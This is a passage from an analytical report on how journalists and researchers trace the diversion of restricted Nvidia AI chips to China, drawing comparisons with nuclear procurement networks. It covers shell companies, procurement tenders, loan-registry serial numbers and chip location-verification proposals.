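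Three years later, the Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* traced the same people to new companies. NESTACC's owner, G.Q. Mirza, had once owned Pegasus's web address and transferred it to Farman Panah, Pegasus's registered manager. When Pegasus bid for a Pakistani oil company's tender in 2018, it named Mirza and NESTACC as its local agents. Trade between the two companies continued for about a year after the listings, then stopped, and new companies took over.

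| Listed company | Date listed | Replacement | Start of the replacement | What linked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus (UAE) | March 2020 | Odyssey | Licensed May 2020, first shipment September 2020 | Panah held shares in Odyssey, and Odyssey's manager had acted for Pegasus |
| NESTACC (Pakistan) | March 2020 | Genesis | Received goods from Odyssey from April 2021 | Mirza was an executive of both, and they shared a building and a delivery address |
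| Odyssey (UAE) | February 2022 | Taantu | Incorporated March 2022 | Taantu took over as Genesis's main supplier, and their websites shared a server in Pakistan |

From July to December 2022 Taantu sent Genesis more than 40 shipments, while Odyssey sent three. Genesis was Taantu's only recorded customer.

Twice, a supplier appeared within about two months of a US listing and began selling to the same small group in Islamabad, and in the first case the listed company's manager held shares in the new one. New trading companies are common in the Emirates and unrelated websites can easily share a server, but coincidence is a poor explanation for all of this together. The evidence about the final user is weaker. The Wisconsin Project writes that some of the goods "may have been diverted" to listed organisations, and its case rests largely on the known customers of NESTACC and Pegasus and on the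 US government's findings about the earlier companies. Genesis also bid for ordinary Pakistani government tenders. As of June 2023, neither Genesis nor Taantu was on the Entity List.

The Wisconsin Project recommends that Commerce name the individuals behind the companies, because Mirza could form a company faster than officials could list one. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that a list also loses value if nobody adds to it, pointing to the long gap in additions after October 2025.

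Li Fangwei, a Chinese dealer also known as Karl Lee, switched company names on a larger scale. He sold metals and other materials to Iran's missile programme from the port city of Dalian. The US Treasury sanctioned his main company, LIMMT, in 2006. In April 2014 federal prosecutors in New York alleged that he had since moved about $8.5 million through American banks under other companies' names, and the Treasury sanctioned eight of those companies the same day. Payments linked the companies, and prosecutors could obtain the records because most dollar transfers between foreign companies pass through a bank in the United States. Private researchers cannot get these records, so they have to infer the connections from directors, addresses and web registrations.

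### Megaspeed's registered owner

Anyone can look up Megaspeed's legal owner. The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming group. According to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business*, 7Road sold it in March 2023 to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is Alice Huang's Chinese name. She joined the board on 6 March, and the company became Megaspeed International the next day.

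She left the board that November, and Megaspeed passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company wholly owned by a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong. According to *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, Swiftdata was founded in October 2023, and Tan became its director on 31 October and Megaspeed's director less than two weeks later. The two companies also share a company secretary.

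On 11 November 2026 a reporter went to Swiftdata's registered address, a unit in a Singapore business complex. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* reports that the interior designers had been there for more than four years. The design firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata and thought someone had borrowed the address. But the designers' company secretary also works for Swiftdata and Megaspeed, so she or the firm she works for may have used one client's address for another. The visit supports the view that Swiftdata is a shell, which is legal for a holding company, but does not show whom Tan might be holding it for.

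Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gave a better reason to doubt the register. It said Huang had remained Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers after leaving the board. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, police concluded that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed offences over Megaspeed's server declarations, but were still investigating the company and six other people.

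In its September 2026 study, C4ADS had said only that Megaspeed has a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" that "may have ties" to China. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS considered the ownership unresolved and noted that a conference had identified Huang as Megaspeed's chairwoman as recently as 2025. The caution is justified, because the register lists Tan as Swiftdata's owner and nobody has published a contract or payment showing that he holds the shares for someone else. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* reports that Tan signed a statement as Megaspeed's chief executive in November 2026, saying that the company took its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously".

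Huang also had her own company, which traded with Megaspeed. It began in Hong Kong in 2018 as VFO Health and Beauty, became VFO Consulting in 2021 and VFO International Group in 2024, and by then was supplying computer components and Nvidia-branded networking equipment. The Straits Times found 105 trade entries with VFO as the seller. The buyer was Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in 90 of them and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in ten. In 13 more entries, the Indonesian subsidiary sold to VFO. One shipment can have several entries, so the total of 118 is not a count of shipments.

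In April 2025 Huang transferred her VFO shares to Linden Vale, a British Virgin Islands company. She resigned as director on 23 June, the day before American officials inspected Megaspeed. In August VFO changed its name to Pine Vale. Linden Vale and Huang Le Limited use the same Tortola address, but so do a great many other companies, because the address belongs to a corporate services firm. The names are perhaps a better clue to who owns Linden Vale, since Huang had previously owned a company called Maple Vale. Linden Vale's beneficial owner is still unknown.

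### The lender behind the servers

Megaspeed's accounts raise a different question about control. Its assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose to almost the same figure, so nearly all the growth came from borrowing, credit or customers' advance payments. Yet its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investments that year. The statement may leave out the subsidiaries, or somebody else may have paid the suppliers directly. The auditors gave the accounts their most favourable opinion, which suggests the figures were properly recorded but doesn't identify the source of the money.

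The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found in Malaysian records that on 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged its IT and network equipment, among other assets, to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The $25.4 million shipment of H800 servers from Los Angeles followed nine days later. A Reuters report, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that the pledge secured a loan, but the size of any loan is not public. Culper Research, an American short seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, had alleged that Alibaba may have put billions of dollars through Apex.

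Alibaba's subsidiary was a lender, not an owner, but it had a claim on the machines and Alibaba was also renting Megaspeed's computing, so Megaspeed may have been buying largely on behalf of one Chinese customer. This matters legally because the October 2023 rule's wording on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China is disputed. Commerce put Apex on the Entity List with Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. Alibaba called this a mistake and said Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips".

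Some accounts of Megaspeed's origins go beyond what the corporate records support. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) calls 7Road a "Chinese government-owned cloud company", while *The Straits Times* describes it as a gaming group listed on the Hong Kong exchange.

### American companies with Chinese parents

In late November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two American buyers with Chinese parent companies, using filings that C4ADS had examined at the network's request. In both cases, researchers could find the parent company in public documents.

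Yuxing InfoTech, a Hong Kong-listed company headquartered in Shenzhen, owns RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. RiCloud was an Nvidia partner by December 2025, ten weeks after it was incorporated, and is now a "preferred" cloud partner with priority access to advanced chips. Nvidia did not answer questions about its background checks. Asked earlier about its partners in China, it told The Wire China for *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) that joining the network "does not mean they receive products from us", which leaves open what RiCloud has received.

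In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model, to Agencia Comercial Spirits for $120 million. Agencia, a Taiwanese whisky importer, had a net income of $609,000 the year before. CBS reports that Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, had also become Agencia's chairman, so he was on both sides of the deal. Agencia described its move into data centres as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. The lease raises the question of who will use the servers, but companies often deal with others that share a director, and the US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. CBS also notes that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college, which might be a reason to investigate further but isn't evidence of where the servers go.

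Aivres, the server maker that supplied much of Megaspeed's hardware, used to be called Inspur Systems. The California subsidiary changed its name after the Commerce Department put Inspur Group and several associated companies on the Entity List in March 2023. According to IBTimes UK, court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group. Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reports that Commerce listed more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, in the same round as firms cited for unsafeguarded nuclear activities. Aivres has never been on the list and did not respond to CBS. It may have changed its name to get past sellers who screen customers by name, but any company that shares a name with a blacklisted group has a commercial reason to change it.

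Based on the published evidence, Nvidia's sales to both companies inside the United States were lawful. A domestic sale is not an export, and the Entity List ordinarily restricts only the companies it names, not their affiliates. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). *The New York Times* counted Aivres shipments from April 2024 to February 2026, and the rule was in force for about six weeks of that period. Aivres sent chips to Megaspeed and another Malaysian company, Aolani, which provide computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. Those exports generally needed no licence if neither buyer had a Chinese parent and Aivres did not know of a plan to send the chips on.

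Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* calls the two companies "fronts". CBS doesn't use the word, and its evidence doesn't support it. RiCloud's parent has public shareholders, and Aivres's parentage is in court records. Both companies are foreign-owned subsidiaries, and calling them fronts implies a deception that nobody has shown.

The closest chip equivalent to the Pakistani replacements is in China. *The New York Times* reported in August 2024 that former executives of Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, founded a server company called Nettrix about six months after Washington blacklisted Sugon in 2019. Nettrix took over some of Sugon's customers, shared a complex with it in eastern China, and became a partner of Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. Staff, customers and premises linked the two firms, much as in Islamabad. But Nettrix built servers for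 a large open market, and its founders did not need to conceal themselves. American suppliers could generally sell it anything below the chip thresholds until the Commerce Department listed it in March 2025.

### Does a Chinese owner imply diversion?

To infer smuggling from ownership, an investigator has to show that the buyer has a Chinese owner, that the owner wanted the machines for use in China, that the machines went there, and that somebody declared a different user or destination. If each claim were 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24 per cent.

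The evidence of Chinese ownership varies by company. RiCloud and Aivres certainly have Chinese parent companies. Megaspeed's owner on paper is Singaporean, and the evidence that somebody else controlled it comes mainly from the Singapore government's finding about Huang. Her influence doesn't prove that a Chinese company owned Megaspeed.

A Chinese parent may also want chips outside China. Yuxing could be investing in data centres for the rental income, and Alibaba could use Megaspeed's machines without moving them. Megaspeed has an unexplained gap in its inventory, but nobody has published evidence that any of RiCloud's servers are missing. Aivres's cargoes went to Malaysia, as its trade records showed. Proving the final claim requires the order forms or end-user statements, which investigators rarely see.

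Smuggling doesn't require a Chinese owner. American prosecutors have charged Greg Lui, a California businessman, in a $300 million case over exports to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They allege that his company, Topmost, bought 100 H100 servers for more than $22 million. He has pleaded not guilty. CBS News found Topmost listed as an "authorized partner" on the website of 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker that says it reported a customer to the authorities. A search for Chinese shareholders would not necessarily have flagged Topmost, or the Supermicro co-founder who denies charges over an alleged $2.5 billion server scheme.

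A company outside the United States, though, can break the rules because of who owns it, even if it diverts no chips. If Tan had been holding Megaspeed for a company headquartered in China, its restricted chips would have needed a licence even if all of them were still running in Malaysia. Proving ownership would then be enough, and investigators would not need to count the machines. With a Pakistani trader, finding the owner is usually only a step towards finding the end user.

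### Trading firms and start-ups

Investigators search company registers in almost the same way for chips as for nuclear goods. C4ADS, the Wisconsin Project and the Singapore reporters all looked for shared officers and addresses and compared company records with shipments. The two fields differ in how many innocent companies show the same patterns.

Taantu is a trader in the Emirates with one customer. It started within a month of its predecessor's blacklisting and uses a web server in Pakistan. Few honest businesses fit that description. Pakistan's market for such goods is also small, and a handful of its buyers account for much of the official concern.

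AI companies can look suspicious for many innocent reasons, such as being founded soon after the first American chip controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of those controls, in November 2022, so many honest AI companies started up just when smugglers also had a reason to set up companies. American prosecutors noted that ALX Solutions, a California exporter, was founded soon after the controls, but that would have meant little without their other evidence. According to the Ukrainian news site Mezha, investigators also found messages about avoiding the law, and payments from companies in Hong Kong and China instead of the stated customers.

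A change of business is just as ambiguous. Megaspeed came out of a gaming company and VFO began in health and beauty, but CoreWeave, one of the largest American neoclouds, began by mining cryptocurrency. Rapid growth on borrowed money is also normal for a neocloud. Chinese ownership is common among lawful customers, too. CBS reports that when Nvidia started sorting its sales by customers' headquarters instead of billing address, its 2024 sales to firms based in China rose by $7.9 billion.

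Investigators can tell a real AI cloud provider from a shell company by checking whether it sells computing. In *MegaSpeed*, a page from a review of AI cloud providers, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tracked a "massive buildout" by MegaSpeed in Malaysia, so the company was more than a registered name. But they could not get access to its cloud service to test it. That does not settle whether MegaSpeed is a front, because a genuine provider that had already rented all its machines to Alibaba might also have turned them away.

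## Evidence at the destination: sellers, buyers' filings and serial numbers

Once a smuggled chip is inside China, the people who handle it have much less reason to hide it. American law forbids sending it there without a licence, but Chinese law does not ban buying, selling or owning it. Traders advertise restricted servers, universities publish their contracts to buy them, and companies pledge them as collateral for bank loans. An investigator who loses track of a server between Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong can look for it at the destination and try to work back to the first sale.

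### Traders who sell openly

Newspapers began by contacting sellers. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and reached 25 of them. A month later *The New York Times* found dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics trade. According to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, one trader showed the reporters evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland that April. Several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, enough for about 25 to 38 eight-chip servers.

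*Financial Times* reporters had better documents. They read dozens of sales contracts and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, they concluded that Chinese distributors had sold at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's processors in about three months of 2025. The most widely available model was the B200, which Washington has never cleared for China. Sellers offered it in ready-built units the size of a large suitcase for about $489,000 each, roughly 50 per cent more than similar machines cost in the United States. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 units, or 16,000 chips if each unit held eight. Some sellers advertised on social media and offered to test the machines for buyers.

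In 2025, Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel that normally tests computer parts, released a film about the chip black market. Its staff travelled to Asia to interview people who handle the chips, and published a timeline of their sources. Viewers can judge the speakers for themselves, unlike readers of an unnamed trader's remarks, though the traders still choose what to disclose.

Counting advertisements is a poor way to measure the trade. Several brokers can offer the same server, and some may not have one yet but hope to find it once a customer has paid. Traders also have an incentive to exaggerate their supply. Contracts are better evidence because two parties have agreed on a price, although either may fail to honor the agreement. The *Financial Times* figure is therefore the firmest of the three newspapers' findings, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate total smuggling.

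The sellers told reporters little about where the chips had come from. *The New York Times* found no evidence that the banned chips on sale came directly from Nvidia, and the *Financial Times* found none that Nvidia knew of the trade. A Shenzhen trader may know only the Hong Kong firm that supplied him. Reporters discovered a large illicit trade while it was going on, which outsiders never did with Khan's sales to Libya. But the reporters could seldom say who had diverted a particular machine.

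Traders may not keep talking so openly. Beijing now discourages purchases of American chips, although Tom's Hardware notes several reports that officials often ignore unofficial imports. If Chinese customs officers started seizing servers, sellers would have the same reason to hide as exporters in Malaysia do.

Centrifuge parts never had a market like this. A trader with an H100 server can sell it to any of thousands of firms, and has to advertise to reach them. Khan's network had a few customers, all governments, and approached them privately. Many of its suppliers lived in countries whose laws required a licence for the goods, so a supplier who talked risked prosecution. One supplier, Henk Slebos, spoke to reporters in defence of his exports, but only in 2005, after the network had collapsed.

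The nearest equivalent was Pakistan's own publicity. At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, Khan's laboratory gave out brochures offering equipment useful for enrichment. That July Pakistan's commerce ministry published a newspaper notice on how to apply to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Readers could take the notice for ordinary export regulation. Like Khan's offer to Iraq ten years earlier, the brochures showed a willingness to sell but not whether anyone had bought.

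### Tenders from universities and institutes

Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders and often the winning bids. Investigators can search these documents for chip names such as "A100" and find the organisation that wants the chip, which they can seldom do with customs data.

Baptista, Potkin and Cherney reviewed hundreds of such documents for the 2024 Reuters report *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*. They found that ten Chinese organisations, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration, had acquired advanced Nvidia chips between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, just after the United States widened its controls. The 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers, and Reuters could not determine whether they had sold stock bought before the controls widened. Nvidia said that the products had been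 widely available before the restrictions. That explanation is plausible for a sale made within weeks of a ban but becomes less so with each year, although chips can be resold second-hand at any time.

For an August 2024 *New York Times* investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations, some on the Entity List, buying restricted chips. The purchases came to $6.48 million over several years, according to Tom's Hardware. The Shenzhen trader described a single shipment worth 16 times as much. Private companies, which have done much of China's AI development, do not have to publish tenders, so this kind of search finds few of the largest buyers.

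C4ADS repeated the search for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. C4ADS reports in *Covert Compute* that the buyers bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars and bought them through companies without Nvidia credentials. An analyst has to read the whole equipment list of a hospital or campus project to find a few processors in it.

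Not all of the published examples are equally good evidence. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the same research, describes four cases:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s.
- Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards, but had not yet chosen a supplier.
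- Peking University's health science centre awarded a contract for Nvidia networking equipment and a Huawei server.
- Minzu University ordered a facial-recognition server, and the fact sheet does not name its chips.

Only the first is an awarded contract for a named, restricted accelerator. C4ADS offers its underlying records on request, so it may have stronger documents for the rest of the 56.

The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted for their military ties. It cautioned that procurement awards name the winning bidder but do not show that the goods arrived, and that not every deal included Nvidia products. The average contract was worth about $250,000, less than the price of one of the servers that traders were selling in Shenzhen.

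Plans and requests are weaker evidence still. In 2025 Bloomberg found investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in western China that were meant to hold about 115,000 H100s and H200s. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that American officials then believed only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached the whole country. Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents suggests the officials' figure was far too low, but the developers had stated only what they hoped to install. A year later Bloomberg identified at least seven universities with military links that were seeking access to H200s. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* notes that it was unclear whether any had succeeded, and that Bloomberg had found no sign of an export violation. An Nvidia spokesperson called it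 "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

The buyer was clearer in a purchase from October 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, published a record of buying two H200s for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist* summarises the Reuters report that uncovered the record. American officials would normally refuse to license H200s for a university on the list. The record names the local supplier but does not show how it obtained the chips, which might have been smuggled or resold by a licensed customer. Reuters also found five contracts under which the university rented computing on H200s and other Nvidia chips.

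Buyers can defeat this method by leaving the chip model out of their filings. WireScreen, a commercial data firm, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, reports that buyers frequently disguised American accelerators inside server systems described as "domestic". The Wire China found that other buyers conceal their own names in official procurement data. Newspaper coverage of tenders gives more buyers a reason to hide these details.

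Nuclear investigators have also used tenders, as C4ADS did for India and the Wisconsin Project did for Pegasus. Those tenders usually showed a relationship between companies, but the goods remained ambiguous. A Chinese tender for A100s identifies the goods, but the investigator still has to find out how a small retailer in Xi'an got them.

### Servers pledged as collateral

A Chinese lender that accepts equipment as security can record its claim in a credit registry run by the central bank, so that other lenders can see the equipment is already pledged. Some entries list serial numbers, since the lender may need to identify the machines if the borrower stops paying. In November 2026 reporters searched this registry for companies connected to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive.

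Much of the equipment they found was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data-centre complex in Shanghai. Its president, Kang Wei, is Huang's husband, according to Reuters. Megaspeed had shown a drawing of the complex in a 2024 presentation to investors, calling it the company's largest data centre without naming the country. Bloomberg also read construction plans for the site. The planned amount of computing would have been extremely difficult to achieve with Chinese chips on the electricity available, according to The Straits Times. The plans suggest an intention to use foreign processors, but the registry entries are better evidence of what was there.

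Reuters examined dozens of entries and counted up to 764 servers and computing modules, valued at $270 million, along with $31 million in networking equipment. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* reports that Century Litong, a Chinese cloud company and Nvidia partner, had leased up to 512 servers between May and December 2024. Wuhu Century Longteng, which Huang's sister had controlled until early 2026, pledged the other 252 modules to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan.

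Reuters warned that the records do not establish that the machines contained banned chips, or how and when they entered China. It also noted that the values are for financed assets and may not represent separate purchases. If a company leased a server from one lender and later refinanced it with another, a simple count would include it twice.

One entry lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 in all, and a combined speed of "989 PFLOPs", which is about 966 trillion operations a second for each processor. If the borrower measured speed on 16-bit numbers, each processor has a total processing performance of about 15,500, close to the H100's. The H200 and H800 have almost the same rating. If the borrower used 8-bit numbers instead, the processors would have been much slower. The declared price of up to $450,000 a server also fits expensive accelerators. Neither the speed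 nor the price identifies the model as surely as a serial number would.

The same Shanghai site had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 networking cards, according to a separate inventory. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server uses eight such cards to connect its processors to other machines, so 10,000 cards would equip about 1,250 servers of that design, many more than Reuters counted. Other servers also use the cards, and some may have been spares. The inventory is therefore a reason to look for more machines there, but it doesn't prove how many exist.

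### From a serial number back to the maker

Manufacturers give each server a serial number so that they can honour its warranty. Many let customers enter the number on a website to check the model and how long the warranty lasts. Reporters can use the same websites, as Bloomberg did for a machine at the Shanghai complex.

Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a server rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filing in November 2026 gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte of Taiwan and gave a model name. The name matched Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Because it was a Blackwell product, the rack was very probably in China illegally.

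Bloomberg then asked Gigabyte who first bought the rack and when, but Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. The Straits Times reports that Shanghai Shuoyao confirmed it is one of Megaspeed's service providers but described the relationship as ordinary commercial cooperation. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack or any other hardware to the site.

This method can go wrong. A clerk may mistype a serial number, though a typo is unlikely to produce the number of a rare and expensive rack. A dishonest borrower might copy the number of someone else's machine to get a loan, but this seems less likely than the rack having been there, because the lender has an obvious interest in inspecting a machine it may one day have to sell. The warranty database doesn't show where the machine is, so reporters relied on the filing for its location.

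In one case, summarised in *Jensen Huang scandal* (2026) on the Nigerian business site Nairametrics, Bloomberg traced servers to their first buyer. A unit of Shanghai Longteng, a company founded by Alice Huang, had pledged 193 servers worth 485 million yuan ($73 million). Twenty-two were Dell machines with H800 chips. Reporters checked their serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sales, who said Dell had sold them to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was then an official Nvidia cloud partner. Business Today notes that nobody has explained how the servers got from Aperia to Shanghai.

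Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Singaporean police arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and the company denies wrongdoing. The published accounts do not give the date of Dell's sale. Before the United States restricted the H800 in autumn 2023, a buyer could lawfully have sent the servers on to China, so the date matters for the export case as well as the fraud charges.

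Even the date of the pledge is uncertain. Nairametrics dates it to January 2025, while ServerNews, a Russian technology site summarising the same Bloomberg article, gives a date a year later. Either way, any H200s among the 52 Supermicro servers in the batch arrived before Beijing let in the first licensed deliveries.

On 2 December 2026 *The New York Times* published the results of a wider search. Its reporters read hundreds of pages of central-bank filings in which borrowers described machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", without mentioning Nvidia. They looked up the serial numbers on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte and identified nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwells, according to the version of the article carried by The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia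 chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026).

The table shows how far reporters got with each group of machines. The groups overlap because the newspapers read filings from the same registry about some of the same companies, so adding the numbers together would count some machines twice.

| Machines | How reporters identified the chips | First buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 Dell servers (Bloomberg) | Filing, with serial numbers checked against Dell's sale by a source | Aperia, Singapore |
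| 52 Supermicro servers (Bloomberg) | Filing, H100 or H200 | Not public |
| 119 Gigabyte servers (Bloomberg) | Not identified | Not public |
| One GB300 rack (Bloomberg) | Serial number in a warranty database | Gigabyte would not say |
| 32 H200 servers at Shanghai Kezhan (Bloomberg) | Borrower's description, no serial numbers | Not public |
| Up to 764 servers and modules (Reuters) | Not established | Not public |
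| Nearly 400 servers (*The New York Times*) | Serial numbers on manufacturers' websites | Not public |

Shanghai Kezhan, the company named on the customs entry for "storage chassis", had also told a lender that it had a server with GB200 chips, another Blackwell product. Without serial numbers, the only evidence of the model is the company's own claim.

Except in the Dell case, reporters know that a machine was in China but not who took it there. Supermicro said it had sold the servers in Bloomberg's filing in compliance with American rules, and it later told *The New York Times* that it did no business with the companies linked to Huang. Both statements could be true if a middleman bought the machines. Gigabyte asked *The New York Times* to share the newspaper's records and said it was looking into the matter. The manufacturers' sales records could identify the first buyer, but journalists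 cannot force the companies to disclose them.

The discoveries also explain little of Megaspeed's missing inventory. If each of the nearly 400 servers held eight chips, they would contain about 3,200, or 6 per cent of the 50,000 chips that Bloomberg could not account for. Nobody has publicly matched any of the servers to a Megaspeed import, and the only ones with a known first buyer went through Aperia.

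### Equipment in Libya and gauges at Natanz

Inspectors who went to Libya in 2004 could physically examine the goods. They could also ask governments for help, and police in several countries could then search the suppliers. The Malaysian police said the centrifuge parts aboard the *BBC China* were in wooden boxes bearing the logo of the factory that had made them. Because the logo identified the maker, the harder task was to show who had ordered the parts and for whom.

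Inspectors found a measuring machine at a Libyan nuclear site made by Mitutoyo, a Japanese manufacturer of precision instruments. In 2006 Tokyo police arrested the company's president and several colleagues over unlicensed exports of two such machines to Scomi Precision Engineering, the Malaysian factory that supplied Libya. Investigators had traced a machine at its destination back to its first foreign buyer by searching the manufacturer. Bloomberg did the same with the Dell servers but needed a willing source.

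Photographs provided evidence about the equipment at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Operators monitor the gas in the centrifuges with accurate gauges called pressure transducers. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, makes transducers that semiconductor factories use in large numbers, but they are subject to export controls because enrichment plants can use them too. Iran published pictures of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring Natanz in 2008. In an indictment made public in 2014, American prosecutors stated that publicly available photographs of the plant showed numerous MKS transducers attached to its centrifuge cascades.

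Prosecutors charged Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, with supplying transducers to Eyvaz, an Iranian company that bought for the nuclear programme. Staff at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary had helped obtain the transducers with export licences issued for other customers or for front companies. MKS itself was not accused. Cheng pleaded guilty in 2015 and was sentenced to nine years the following month.

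Anyone who knew the product could have recognised the MKS gauges in the pictures. But a photograph without a legible serial number identifies only the make, and MKS had thousands of lawful customers in China. The prosecutors built their case on the companies' correspondence and licence applications. A picture of a Supermicro logo in a Shenzhen warehouse also identifies only the make, but with a server's serial number an investigator can at least ask about a particular sale.

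### Chips that report where they are

Investigators can use tenders, loan entries and photographs only if someone at the destination discloses them. Some lawmakers and researchers have proposed that chips report their location to the manufacturer or a government instead.

One method of locating a chip measures how long it takes to reply to a message. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, which limits how quickly a reply can arrive. A server in Johor can reply to a computer in nearby Singapore within a couple of milliseconds, but if it were in Shanghai, almost 4,000 kilometres away, the round trip would take nearly 40. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the server is nearby, while a slow one is ambiguous because network congestion also causes delays. The manufacturer must also be sure that the right chip is replying, because a smuggler could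 leave a substitute in Johor.

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses operating data from the servers and the delay in their communications. In November 2026 Nvidia decided to make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, writes that its records feed into audits by BIS and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, a figure that Megaspeed's imports alone had exceeded.

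Nvidia's requirement applies to companies that rent out computing, but a smuggler can buy through an ordinary trading company. Nvidia will also keep inspecting sites in person, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalty for customers who fail to comply. If a machine goes to China, its new owner can stop it from reporting by keeping it off Nvidia's servers. Nvidia would then see only that the machine had stopped reporting, which would also happen if it broke down or went into storage. This is still better than waiting for the next inspection, because Nvidia could ask about a specific machine within days.

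In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification a legal requirement for advanced AI chips. Vietnam Star reports that eight lawmakers from both parties backed the bill, and that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible "backdoors". Nvidia's November requirement is a company policy, so Nvidia could change it without asking Congress.

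Nvidia has resisted going further. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Reporting a chip's location does not disable it, so Nvidia can require location reporting while opposing kill switches. Several Japanese makers of precision machine tools, which can shape centrifuge parts, have accepted a stricter arrangement. They fit a device that detects when somebody has moved the machine and locks it until the manufacturer approves the new site. However, machine tools stay in place for years, while data centres move and replace servers much more often.

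Location checks would help outside investigators most by producing a list of serial numbers. If Nvidia or BIS published the numbers of machines that had stopped reporting, a journalist could search for them in the Chinese loan registry. If one turned up, the journalist would already know which customer had last reported it. Smugglers could also read the list and would probably leave the numbers out of their next loan application. Lenders would then have to decide whether to accept a server they could not identify.

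## Volume and commodity channels: why a diverted chip is hard to single out

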